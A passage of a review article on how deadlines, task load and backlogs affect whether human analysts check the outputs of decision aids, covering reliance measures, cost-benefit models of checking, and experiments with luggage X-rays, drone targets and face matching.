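# How time pressure and workload affect whether analysts check machine outputs

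## What it means to check a machine output, and how pressure is measured

Analysts in intelligence, policing and disaster response turn raw material into findings that other people act on. The material includes satellite and drone images, radar returns, intercepted signals, and open sources such as news reports and social media posts. Increasingly, software processes this material first. It finds the vehicles in an image, matches a face, ranks documents or drafts a report, and the analyst starts from the result. The analyst still makes the final decision and is expected to notice when the software is wrong. Many researchers on automation suspect that short deadlines and heavy workloads make this less likely, because people in a hurry check less and so accept more of the software's errors.

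A *machine output* is anything software presents to an analyst as a finding: a detection, match, score, recommendation, summary or draft report. A *decision aid* is a system that gives a person such an output but leaves the final decision to them. *Verification*, or checking, means comparing a machine output with the underlying data or an independent source before using it.

### One detection, from sensor to report

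A satellite photographs a stretch of desert road. Software on the ground corrects the image for distortion and fixes its position on the map. A detector then draws a box around a dark shape, labels it "truck" and attaches a confidence score of 0.87. The box joins a queue on an analyst's screen. If the analyst accepts it, a line goes into a report: one truck, this place, this time. Before that happens, the analyst could check the detection in several ways (the durations are rough illustrations):

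- Enlarge the pixels inside the box and judge whether the shape is a truck. This takes a few seconds.
- Call up older images of the same spot, in case the "truck" has stood there for a year and is a shed. This takes a minute or more, provided the archive is at hand.
- Search the rest of the image for vehicles that the detector missed. This can take many minutes, since no box marks where to look.
- Find an independent source, such as a radar image or a photograph from the ground. This takes hours, or days if someone must first collect it.

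After the line is in the report, checking gets harder, because a reader of the report sees a sentence and no pixels.

Experiments in other fields give firmer figures for how much time checking takes. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system with a built-in reference book. Students who opened the reference spent roughly a quarter of their task time in it. Some experimenters set the time themselves. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, cite a study that imposed a 30-second time penalty for each check.

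The remaining terms describe what the analyst does with the box. *Reliance* is acting on a machine output, whether it is right or wrong. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly. Kohn and colleagues use it only for leaving a system alone while it raises no alarm, and call following its alarms and recommendations "compliance". *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong machine output when the person could have found the error. Reporting a truck is overreliance if the shape is plainly a shed at full magnification, but not if nobody could tell from that image. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. An analyst may distrust the detector and still use its boxes because the report is due.

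*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contradicting information, or to stop looking for such information. It leads to two sorts of error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines a commission error as following a wrong direction from the system, and an omission error as failing to act because the system gave no alert. Reporting the shed as a truck is a commission error, and overlooking a real truck that has no box is an omission error. Guarding against that omission error requires the slow search of the whole image. *Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of an automated process because attention has gone to other tasks.

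*Time pressure* is a limit on the time for a decision that is shorter than the person would choose to take, as when an analyst would spend half an hour on the image but the briefing starts in ten minutes. *Task load* is the amount of work imposed from outside, here the number of boxes, screens and messages to handle at once. *Workload* is the effort the task load requires of the person, and it differs between a novice and a veteran who face the same queue. *Amplification* is an increase in overreliance caused by time pressure or task load, as distinct from a general loss of accuracy.

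### Four measures

The most direct measure is whether the person opened the raw data. Lyell and colleagues logged whether each student opened the reference page for the medicine, and what share of the task time the student spent reading it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) measured "verification intensity" by time spent, clicks and pages visited in *Check the box!*, an experiment on software that ranks job applicants. An imagery unit could log the same things without disturbing anyone. But opening a page is a weak guarantee of understanding it. In the prescribing experiment, 45.9 per cent of participants who opened a page contradicting a false alert still followed the alert.

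For images, a finer measure is how much of the picture the person searched. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, showed novices an X-ray of a bag for a fifth of a second and then greyed it out. Participants used the mouse to move a small window over the picture, uncovering about a sixteenth of it at a time, until they decided whether the bag held a gun or a knife. The computer added up the area uncovered. This measure reveals partial checking that a log of opened files would not show, though the method makes searching slower and more deliberate than a glance across a normal screen.

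Other researchers leave the search alone and look at the decision. They ask for an answer, show the machine's answer and ask again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formula:

*switch fraction = decisions changed to match the machine ÷ decisions on which person and machine at first disagreed*

The switch fraction counts only cases where the person first disagreed with the machine, because a person who already agreed gives no sign of having relied on it. The agreement fraction, a simpler figure, is the share of all decisions that match the machine, so it mixes reliance with coincidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice and also 20 used lay participants. Analysts who work from detections rarely give a first answer, since the box is already on the image when they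 open it. Asking for a first answer also guarantees an independent look at the data, and that look may disappear under pressure. Switch fractions from such experiments may therefore understate how far people follow an output that they see first.

None of these figures measure whether the machine was right, so researchers also count how often people accept a wrong output, though their definitions differ. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, every wrong output that survives into the final decision is a case of overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the person initially disagreed with the machine, and measures how often they switched to its answer when it was wrong. Both methods require knowing which outputs were wrong. Experimenters who planted the errors know this, but a commander reading last night's detections usually does not, so evidence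 from live operations tends to consist of access logs, interviews and the occasional error that came to light. Acceptance is harder to define for draft reports because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's text can be partly correct.

### Why more reliance is not in itself a fault

Suppose a machine makes 100 detections, of which 92 are right, and an analyst would judge 65 of the 100 correctly without help. An analyst who accepts every detection gets 92 right, a gain of 27, but also lets all 8 of the machine's errors into the report.

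Whether the analyst could have done better depends on where the two go wrong. Suppose that each item has a yes-or-no answer and that the analyst's mistakes have nothing to do with the machine's. Multiplying the rates and rounding gives this breakdown:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone would be right | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Analyst alone would be wrong | 32 | 3 | 35 |
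| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The analyst and the machine agree on 63 items before the analyst has seen the machine's answers, so the agreement fraction is a poor measure of reliance. On the other 37, an analyst who always knew which answer was right would side with the machine 32 times and against it 5 times, and would get 97 items right overall. An analyst who also sided with the machine 32 times, but picked those cases at random, would get about 88 right, which is fewer than the 92 from always following the machine.

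Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their definitions on this difference. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the machine when the two disagree:

*γ = Pr(final decision = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ person's own answer)*

The appropriate level of reliance is the one a perfectly rational person would reach with the same information, and overreliance is anything above it. The shortfall from the best possible score has two parts, a loss from relying too much or too little and a loss from failing to tell good outputs from bad. The analyst who scored 88 has the ideal level of reliance, so all 9 points lost are of the second kind. If nothing on the screen distinguishes a good box from a bad one, the rational level in the example is 100 per cent, and the 8 errors result from a good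 policy. If a few seconds at full magnification would expose 5 of them, accepting those 5 is overreliance.

The choice of denominator also affects the measured rate. Suppose the analyst would have caught 5 of the 8 errors alone, but rejects only 2 of those 5 and accepts every other output. The traditional count gives 6 wrong outputs accepted out of 8, or 75 per cent. *Adjust for Trust* counts only the errors the analyst would have caught alone, which gives 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. Rates from different studies are comparable only when the studies use the same denominator.

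### The test for amplification

People make more mistakes in a hurry with or without a machine. A study that finds more wrong answers under a deadline has therefore not yet found amplification. Pressure must raise the acceptance of wrong outputs by more than it lowers unaided accuracy. In statistics this is an *interaction* between pressure and the aid: the effect of the one depends on the presence of the other. Continuing with the 100 detections and invented figures:

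| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the machine, of 100 | 65 | 55 |
| Right answers with the machine, of 100 | 94 | 92 |
| Machine errors accepted, of 8 | 4 | 8 |

Without a deadline, the analyst catches 4 of the machine's 8 errors and wrongly rejects 2 good boxes, which leaves 94 correct decisions. Under the deadline, the analyst accepts everything, so acceptance of wrong outputs rises by 50 points, from 50 to 100 per cent. Unaided accuracy falls by 10 points, assuming the fall is the same on the 8 items the machine gets wrong. The 40-point difference is amplification. If acceptance had risen only from 50 to 60 per cent, the deadline would have made the analyst worse at the job in general but no more dependent on the machine.

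The middle row of the table shows that time pressure lowers total accuracy by only 2 points with the machine, compared with 10 without it. A researcher who reported only total accuracy would correctly conclude that the aid protects people from time pressure, but would miss that the analyst had stopped catching errors. Amplification shows up only in the items that the machine got wrong.

The test needs four conditions: with and without the aid, each with and without pressure. Rieger and colleagues used this design. They gave one group 5 seconds per bag and another 10, and everyone worked half the time with an aid that was right in 85 per cent of cases. Many experiments lack some of these conditions. Only about 5 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis compared accuracy with and without advice, although the first answer in a two-step experiment, given before the advice, can stand in for unaided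 performance.

Accurate machines also produce few errors to study. The luggage aid missed one weapon in each block of 60 bags, so each participant had only two chances to miss a weapon that the machine had also missed. Experimenters often use a less accurate machine to get more errors (those in *Adjust for Trust* were right 71 and 64 per cent of the time), but people may well treat a machine that errs every third time differently from one that errs once in twelve. Studies will also find that pressure increases overreliance very little where it is already nearly complete. If people accept 95 per cent of wrong outputs with unlimited time, pressure can add at most 5 percentage points.

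### Deadlines, competing tasks, queues and fatigue

"Pressure" covers several conditions that studies often treat as one. Kahn and colleagues group time constraints, task difficulty, workload and stress together as factors that can worsen or reduce automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. A study of clinicians in all three circumstances at once could not show which one made them miss errors.

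A deadline limits the time for one decision, so a person may give the image full attention and still run out of time. Experimenters can set a deadline exactly, but they usually compare a tight limit with a looser one. The 10-second group in the luggage experiment also worked against a visible countdown, so its results reflect reduced time pressure rather than none.

People doing several tasks at once may have enough time but too little attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) traces automation complacency to this situation, in which manual tasks compete with the automated one. A single task can also impose a heavy load. In their systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in single tasks too, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify.

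A long queue sets no time limit on any single item, but time spent on one item leaves less for the rest, so the analyst has to decide how to divide it. Lyell and colleagues created a similar condition by varying the number of prescriptions on a list. Students took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds for three prescriptions and 5 minutes 25 seconds for eight, or about 55 and 41 seconds per prescription. Some of that difference may come from reading the patient's history only once.

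Fatigue depends on the hours already worked, so an hour-long experiment can hardly produce it. It also persists after the queue is empty and the deadline has passed.

Researchers can count deadlines, tasks and queue lengths from outside, but they cannot count workload. Instead, they ask people to rate their effort or watch how well they perform a small second task alongside the main one. Kohn and colleagues report that a single question has measured workload as accurately as much longer questionnaires. Without a measure of workload, researchers who find no effect of pressure cannot rule out that their participants were never under much of it.

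## Theories of why pressure should reduce checking

There are three main explanations for why analysts under pressure would check less. People short of time skip steps, and checking is an easy one to skip. People with several tasks may have no attention to spare for the raw data, even when it is open in front of them. People with a long queue may decide that a check is not worth the time. The remedy would be more time in the first case, fewer tasks in the second, and quicker checks or higher stakes in the third. There is also a case for the opposite prediction, that busy people ignore the machine.

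### Speeding up, filtering and leaving out

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, list the usual responses to a short deadline: *acceleration* (working through information faster), *filtering* (giving some information more attention than the rest) and *omission* (ignoring some information). An analyst checking a detection labelled "truck" might accelerate by looking at the enlarged pixels for two seconds instead of five, filter by focusing on the object's shape and barely looking at its surroundings, or omit a step by not opening the archive of older images.

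The idea goes back to J. G. Miller's work on information overload in 1960, and Peter Wright applied it to deadlines in 1974. Wright found that hurried people concentrated on the bad points of their options and neglected the good ones. Some later experimenters found the reverse. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, reconcile the results by suggesting that people keep whatever information matters most to the task and ignore the rest. On this view, an analyst who regards the detector's label as the most important thing on the screen will read the label and ignore the image itself.

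Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) recorded these responses in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*. Sixteen students chose among gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were hidden behind 20 boxes on a screen. A box opened only while the mouse pointer was inside it, so the computer could log each time a student opened one. The students had unlimited time on half of the problems and 15 seconds on the other half.

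| Average per problem | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Total time looking | 25.7 s | 8.1 s |
| Time per look | 0.67 s | 0.49 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% |

At their unhurried pace, the students would have made about 12 looks in those 8.1 seconds. They sped up and made almost 17, about 18 fewer than the 35 they made when unhurried. The screen had only 20 boxes, so at least 15 of those 35 looks must have been repeats, which are the closest thing to checking in this task. Under the deadline, the students made too few looks to open every box even once.

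Payne and colleagues then gave ten other students 25 seconds. These students also looked at the information faster, but they filtered only slightly and showed no sign of changing how they chose. From the two experiments, Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then filter, and switch to a simpler method only if that is not enough. The evidence for this order is weak because it comes from comparing two small groups. If this order holds for analysts, a mild deadline would make checks quicker without removing them, and checks would disappear fairly suddenly once working faster was no longer enough.

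A machine output makes omission easier. Without a detector, an analyst has to look at the image to have anything to report, but a detector supplies an answer that the analyst can report without checking. Omission should therefore produce amplification, because analysts under a deadline skip a step that exists only when there is an output to check. Acceleration should mostly make analysts less accurate with or without the detector.

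Palada, Neal and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the causes of adapting and failing to adapt to time pressure*, describe a mechanism that could weaken checking even when the analyst skips no step. In their model, a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one answer reaches a threshold. People can adapt to pressure by gathering evidence faster, lowering the threshold, or shifting their bias towards one answer. An analyst who starts with a bias towards "accept" needs very little evidence from the image to reach that answer's threshold. The analyst would still open the image, so an access log would record a check.

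Skipping some information can be the right response to time pressure. Payne and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing and scored them from 0, for a random choice, to 1, for the best available. Weighing every attribute of every option scored 1 without a time limit, but in one type of problem it fell to 0.2 under the tightest limit. A cruder method, which discards options that fail on the most important attribute and then moves to the next attribute, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. It did better under the tightest limit because it had roughly assessed all the options when time ran out. By the same logic, an analyst with 60 detections and ten minutes probably does better to glance at all of them than to check the first five properly.

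A deadline also does not always make people do less. Maule and Summers asked 220 experienced professionals, most of them managers, about a recent decision under time pressure and identified six ways of adapting, more than laboratory research had described. Earlier experiments had suggested that some people let the deadline pass. In *Effects of time-pressure on decision-making under uncertainty* (2000), half of the participants had a deadline and half had unlimited time. Maule and Summers report that those with the deadline felt more anxious but also more energetic, and they link the energy to greater involvement and harder work. In an office, people can also skip a break or stay late, which an hour-long experiment does not allow. Some analysts may therefore keep checking under pressure by working into the evening.

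### Looking without taking it in

The attention model comes from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which treats automation complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process. Attention is limited, and a person with several tasks gives it to the ones that will visibly suffer without it. A task that software already handles gets less attention because it can go unwatched for a while with no apparent harm. This neglect reinforces itself because each time the analyst pays little attention and nothing seems to go wrong, doing so looks safer, until an obvious failure makes it look risky. The classic example is a 1993 flight-simulation experiment in which people overlooked failures of an automated system when they also had manual tasks to perform.

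In this model, an analyst can open data that contradicts the machine without taking it in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked for this effect using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. To verify most diagnoses, participants had to click open two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had two side tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

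Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can accept a wrong diagnosis in three ways. Some open only part of the evidence. Some see the contradiction and accept the machine's diagnosis anyway. Others open all the evidence but fail to register what it shows, which they compare to looking without seeing. Incomplete checking seems to be the most common. In two earlier studies with a similar simulation, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not verified it properly. But in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, nearly half of those who opened the contradicting page still followed the false alert.

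People also check shallowly when they are under no pressure, which makes the attention model harder to support. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, 87 per cent used at least one fact-checking tool, yet overreliance persisted. Some participants checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Examples of people who checked an output and still missed its errors are therefore weak evidence for an effect of load. If the model is correct, such cases should become more frequent as the number of competing tasks rises.

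It is also hard to say how much neglect is too much, since every look at the automated task takes attention from another one. Without an optimum for comparison, a researcher cannot tell whether an operator who ignores a reliable machine is being complacent or sensible. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model for flight simulations that scores each way of dividing attention and finds the best one. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum.

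The attention model implies that the number of tasks an analyst handles at once matters more than the time allowed for each image. An analyst who is also answering messages and watching a second feed may miss a contradiction even with minutes left to examine the image.

### When a check is worth its minutes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, often unconsciously, and that overreliance is therefore not an unavoidable feature of the mind. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when the AI's explanation was easier to check. In a study with 114 people, it also fell as the payment for a correct answer rose.

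The trade-off fits in one line. A check is worth making when

*chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss from a missed error > minutes per check × value of a minute*

Suppose that 8 per cent of a detector's outputs are wrong and that a check finds 70 per cent of the errors. A missed error costs 60 minutes of work to put right, and a check takes 3 minutes. The average gain from a check is

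*0.08 × 0.70 × 60 = 3.36 minutes*

or about 3.4 minutes, for an outlay of 3. Checking pays, but only just. Now a backlog builds up and a minute at the screen becomes worth twice as much as usual. The check costs the equivalent of 6 ordinary minutes and still gains 3.4, so the analyst does better to skip it. In fact a rise of 12 per cent in the value of a minute would have been enough.

A backlog makes each minute more valuable because it could be spent on another item. *When time is money* reports two experiments on this kind of time pressure, which comes from opportunity cost. Participants generally adapted their methods to it, though not always successfully.

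Under this rule, pressure should eliminate the archive search long before it eliminates a quick look at full magnification. A ten-second look that found 40 per cent of the errors would gain 1.9 minutes, and the time it took would count as only a third of a minute even when time is worth double. The chance of finding the error matters as much as the time a check takes, and asking the same machine again may have almost no chance of finding anything.

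The rule also leaves out the harm that checking can do. If checking led the analyst to reject one in a hundred correct outputs, and each rejection lost the same 60 minutes, the average loss would be 0.55 minutes, more than the 0.36 minutes that checking would otherwise save on balance. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a fuller calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It includes the false alarms and misses of both.

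A real check can also be longer or shorter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models it as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn anything up. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and costs 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking then pays only if more than 0.85 per cent of outputs are wrong. The threshold is

*minutes to find an error ÷ (loss if missed − minutes to repair) = 5 ÷ (600 − 10)*

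Above the threshold, the best length for a check grows with the logarithm of the error rate. For a machine that errs 8 per cent of the time, the best check takes about 11 minutes. If the analyst's time becomes twice as valuable while the loss from a missed error stays the same, the threshold rises to 1.7 per cent and the best check shortens to just under 8 minutes. The share of outputs that go out with an undetected error doubles, from 0.85 to 1.7 per cent. The analyst still checks every output and would appear diligent in a log of opened files.

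All of this depends on what analysts believe about the machine's error rate, and they may be wrong. Lijo shows that a person who thinks the machine is more accurate than it is will finish sooner and let more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI model that reviewed briefs drafted by another AI, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate.

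Pressure can create such a false belief without anyone misinforming the analyst. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes simulated users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and spend extra effort verifying it. They learn how reliable the AI is only when they verify, and unchecked use leads them to overestimate it. In the example above, an analyst who checks 100 outputs will find between 5 and 6 errors on average. One who has time for only 20 checks has nearly a one-in-three chance of finding none, and may conclude that the detector rarely fails. An analyst who concludes this will see no reason to check when the backlog clears, even though checking would be worthwhile again.

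### Who bears the loss

The rule can give the analyst and the organisation different answers, because they do not bear the same losses. Lijo notes that the cost of a missed error often falls on someone else. Suppose the 60 minutes in the first example are only the analyst's share, spent on correcting the report and explaining the mistake. A drone crew and a planning team lose another 240 minutes over a truck that turns out to be a shed. For the organisation, a check gains

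*0.08 × 0.70 × 300 = 16.8 minutes*

which is well above the cost of 6 even during the backlog. Over 100 outputs, the analyst who skips the checks saves five hours at the screen. The checks would have caught between 5 and 6 errors, which now cost the organisation about 28 hours. Counting each hour at the screen double, the organisation is still 18 hours worse off, although the analyst has correctly worked out where their own interest lies.

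Supervisors may even reward analysts for not checking. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same machine-written brief, which contains two wrong figures. One checks it against the sources, corrects the figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is far more productive, but someone else runs into the errors later.

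Skipping a check may be right for the organisation if the next item in the queue might be a warning of an attack, because delay would harm everyone. Skipping does harm when analysts feel the full consequences of being late but only a small part of the consequences of being wrong. Telling them to be more careful then changes none of the terms in the rule.

### Why busy people may ignore the machine instead

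Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the term *disuse* in 1997 for the neglect of automation that would have helped. Frequent false alarms encourage disuse, and a heavy workload should make it worse. Suppose that software sends an analyst alerts of which only 5 in 100 are real, that checking one takes a minute, and that catching a real event is worth 30 minutes of the analyst's time. Checking an alert then gains 1.5 minutes on average and takes 1, so the analyst checks. If a backlog makes each minute twice as valuable, the minute spent checking is worth 2 of the original minutes. That is more than the 1.5 gained, so the analyst does better to ignore the alerts or turn them off.

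The same pressure leads analysts to accept detections unchecked and to ignore alerts, because both take less work than checking. If the analyst does nothing, a detection already in the draft report stays there, whereas an unopened alert has no effect. An analyst who ignores alerts will miss the real events among the false ones, even though this is not overreliance on the machine. In a study that measures only the acceptance of wrong outputs, ignoring alerts would look like an improvement.

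Disuse can also occur without false alarms, because learning to use a machine takes time. Boussemart and colleagues had participants assign missiles to missions, with the option of asking software for a plan. Some refused to use the software because they did not know the algorithm and had heard that its plans were not the best possible, and most of them thought learning about it was not worth the effort. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the software when their orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. These remarks come from a debriefing, and the group as a whole used the software more under time pressure. They suggest that pressure can lead some people to use a machine less even when average use rises.

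### Findings that would tell the explanations apart

The coping and cost-benefit explanations overlap, because Payne and colleagues themselves say people choose methods by balancing effort and accuracy. The two differ clearly only when there is enough time for the check. Skipping it is then a choice, which it isn't for an analyst with 5 seconds to do a 3-minute check. The attention explanation differs from both because the analyst may overlook data that is already open on the screen.

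| Explanation | Tight deadline, one task | Several tasks, enough time per item | Higher reward for accuracy, same pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with short time | Raw data stays closed once speeding up is not enough | Little change | Little change if the check no longer fits |
| Divided attention | People take in what they have time to open | People open the data but do not take it in | Partial recovery at best |
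| Cost and benefit | People drop slow checks and keep quick ones | People check less if the other tasks make minutes more valuable | Checking returns |

The most informative experiment would set a deadline that leaves just enough time to check, vary the number of other tasks, and pay some participants much more for catching the machine's errors. If the higher payment restored checking, that would show people had chosen to check less. The payment result of Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests such a choice, but their participants faced no deadline. Higher pay might also improve attention, so a partial recovery would be hard to interpret.

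The experimenters would also need to ask participants what the raw data had shown, because an access log can't show whether someone who opened a reading that contradicted the machine took it in. People who opened the reading but cannot recall it fit the attention explanation, particularly if they become more common as tasks are added. Those who remember it but followed the machine anyway weighed the evidence, and more time or fewer tasks might not change their minds.

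## Experiments that shorten the time to inspect an image

A deadline on a single image is the easiest kind of pressure to create in a laboratory. Experimenters show a picture with a machine's answer and allow only a few seconds to look. Researchers have done this with luggage X-rays, pairs of faces and tissue samples, usually with limits of 2 to 10 seconds. They have also used simulated searches for targets from a drone. The pace resembles that of an analyst clearing a long queue of detections, but it is far too fast for an analyst writing an assessment.

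Some researchers measured how much of the image people searched, others measured how often people followed the aid, and a few measured how often people accepted its errors. Evidence of a change in one measure is not evidence of a change in the others, because people can search less without following the aid more, and can follow it more without accepting more of its errors.

### A deadline that improved results

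*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises an experiment that Stephen Rice and David Keller published in 2009, in which participants worked with a highly reliable aid. Participants with enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and scored lower than the aid would have scored alone. Those under time pressure tended to follow the recommendations and matched or beat the aid's score.

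People can score higher without catching more errors, since someone who blindly follows a highly reliable aid scores well but accepts every error it makes. But participants in Rice and Keller's experiment who scored higher than the aid cannot have only followed it blindly, because they must have corrected more of its answers than they changed from right to wrong.

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) varied both the deadline and the aid's reliability in a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets. Participants depended on the aid more under time pressure, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable. With an unreliable aid, results got worse under pressure. Hurried participants may have accepted more wrong outputs, or they may have seen less in the time they had. An overall score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

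People can also keep following an aid after time pressure ends. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2010), 72 students looked for targets in two sessions with an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Some worked under time pressure in both sessions, some in neither, and some in only the first or only the second. Students who started under pressure did just as well in the second session whether or not the deadline remained, because they kept following the aid even when they had time to overrule it. That habit works well with an aid this reliable, but an analyst who learned the job during a crisis might carry it over to a less reliable detector and might not check its outputs even when there was time.

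Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find, and the deadline helped less when the targets were easy. People who can find a target unaided have little to gain from following a machine, so the benefit depends on how much the aid outperforms them. If a detector were much better than its user at spotting small vehicles but no better at spotting ships, the user would benefit from following it only for vehicles.

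According to *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023), Rice and Keller explained their result by saying that a deadline rushes people's thinking and moves them from deliberate towards intuitive decisions. To test whether stress does the same without a deadline, McGuire and Bernkopf studied 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. Participants picked the next number in a sequence, with advice from one AI that was right 90 per cent of the time and another that was right 60 per cent of the time. About half of them first went through a standard procedure for causing stress, and both their anxiety scores and levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose. But when they disagreed with an AI, they switched to its answer no more often overall than the calmer group did. Among men who did not know that correct answers earned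 them money, stress lowered reliance on the better AI. The task involved no images, but the result suggests that people in Rice and Keller's experiment followed the machine more often because they were short of time, not because the time pressure stressed them.

### Luggage X-rays

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, at the Technical University of Berlin, studied a similar question and got a less favourable result. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure* (2020) reports two experiments in which people screened luggage X-rays alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. Each participant had 4.5 seconds per image in one condition and 9 seconds in the other. The experiments differed in when the aid's advice appeared.

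When the advice came before people looked at the X-ray, time pressure lowered their performance whether or not they had an aid. If hurried participants had switched to following the highly reliable aid, as those in Rice and Keller's study did, their performance should have stayed the same or improved. When the advice came after people had looked at the X-ray, time pressure hurt only those working without an aid. Even then, pressure never raised overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

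A shorter look at an image leaves people with more wrong first impressions, which advice that arrives afterwards can correct. This could explain why the aid gave protection in the second experiment, even if hurried people did not trust it more. Analysts who work from detections are in the same position as people in the first experiment, where the aid gave no protection.

Rieger and colleagues examined search more closely in a 2021 experiment in which people moved a small window over a greyed-out X-ray. The 45 participants were novices, with 21 in the 5-second group and 24 in the 10-second group. Time pressure lowered accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent. Missed weapons rose more than false alarms, by 9.4 percentage points compared with 4.0. Part of the rise in misses may come from the scoring rule, since participants knew that running out of time counted as answering "no weapon".

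People can stop searching a bag when they find a weapon, but they have to search all of it to be sure it is safe. With the 10-second limit, participants took about 3 seconds to find a weapon and about 6.5 seconds to clear a bag correctly, so a 5-second limit mainly shortens the search of safe bags. The mouse records are consistent with this. Participants uncovered 47.2 per cent of the picture when the bag held no weapon and 27.2 per cent when it did. The gap was 22.7 percentage points with the 10-second limit and 16.8 with the 5-second limit, because hurried participants gave up earlier on bags in which they had found nothing.

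The gap was 22.0 points when people worked alone and 18.0 when they had the aid, so the aid, like time pressure, led people to stop sooner. If the two effects add together, an analyst would search least when both hurried and aided. That would not mean that either effect amplifies the other, and Rieger and colleagues found no interaction between time pressure and the aid in area searched, accuracy or response time.

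The records also show two of the coping responses described by Payne and colleagues. Hurried participants uncovered safe bags about 50 per cent faster (13.8 per cent of the picture per second, compared with 9.3) but still covered less of them. They also seem to have filtered, concentrating on the quarter of the picture where Rieger and colleagues had placed 70 per cent of the weapons. Under the tighter limit, people were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, whereas those with 10 seconds were equally accurate in both cases. Imagery analysts who did the same would be more likely to miss a vehicle parked in an unusual place.

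The aid may have made no difference to the effect of pressure because it was slightly less accurate than the participants. It was right 85 per cent of the time, while they were right 88.3 per cent of the time without it and 86.3 per cent with it, so relying on it more would have gained them little. Rieger and colleagues also point out that earlier experimenters had used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people no choice but to depend on the machine.

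It also matters that most of the aid's errors were false alarms. In each block of 60 bags, it raised 8 false alarms and missed 1 weapon, so its "threat" signal was right 29 times out of 37 (78 per cent) and its "no threat" signal 22 times out of 23 (96 per cent). People who stopped early after a "no threat" signal were relying on the more accurate of the two signals. The experiment provides little evidence about aids that often miss threats, with which stopping early is dangerous. Its two groups of just over 20 people were also too small to detect a modest interaction reliably.

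Rieger and Manzey studied time pressure again in *Understanding the impact of time pressure and automation support in a visual search task* (2022), using a simulated medical search. According to Hua, Hancock and Carragher's summary in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), time pressure lowered performance, but a highly reliable aid made the drop smaller. People searched less of the X-ray when they were under more pressure, and also when they had the aid. Even with the aid, they did worse than the aid alone. Hua and colleagues take the reduced searching as a sign of increased reliance. That is reasonable for the reduction linked to the aid, but the luggage experiment showed that people also search less under a deadline when no machine is involved.

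### Matching faces in 2, 5 or 10 seconds

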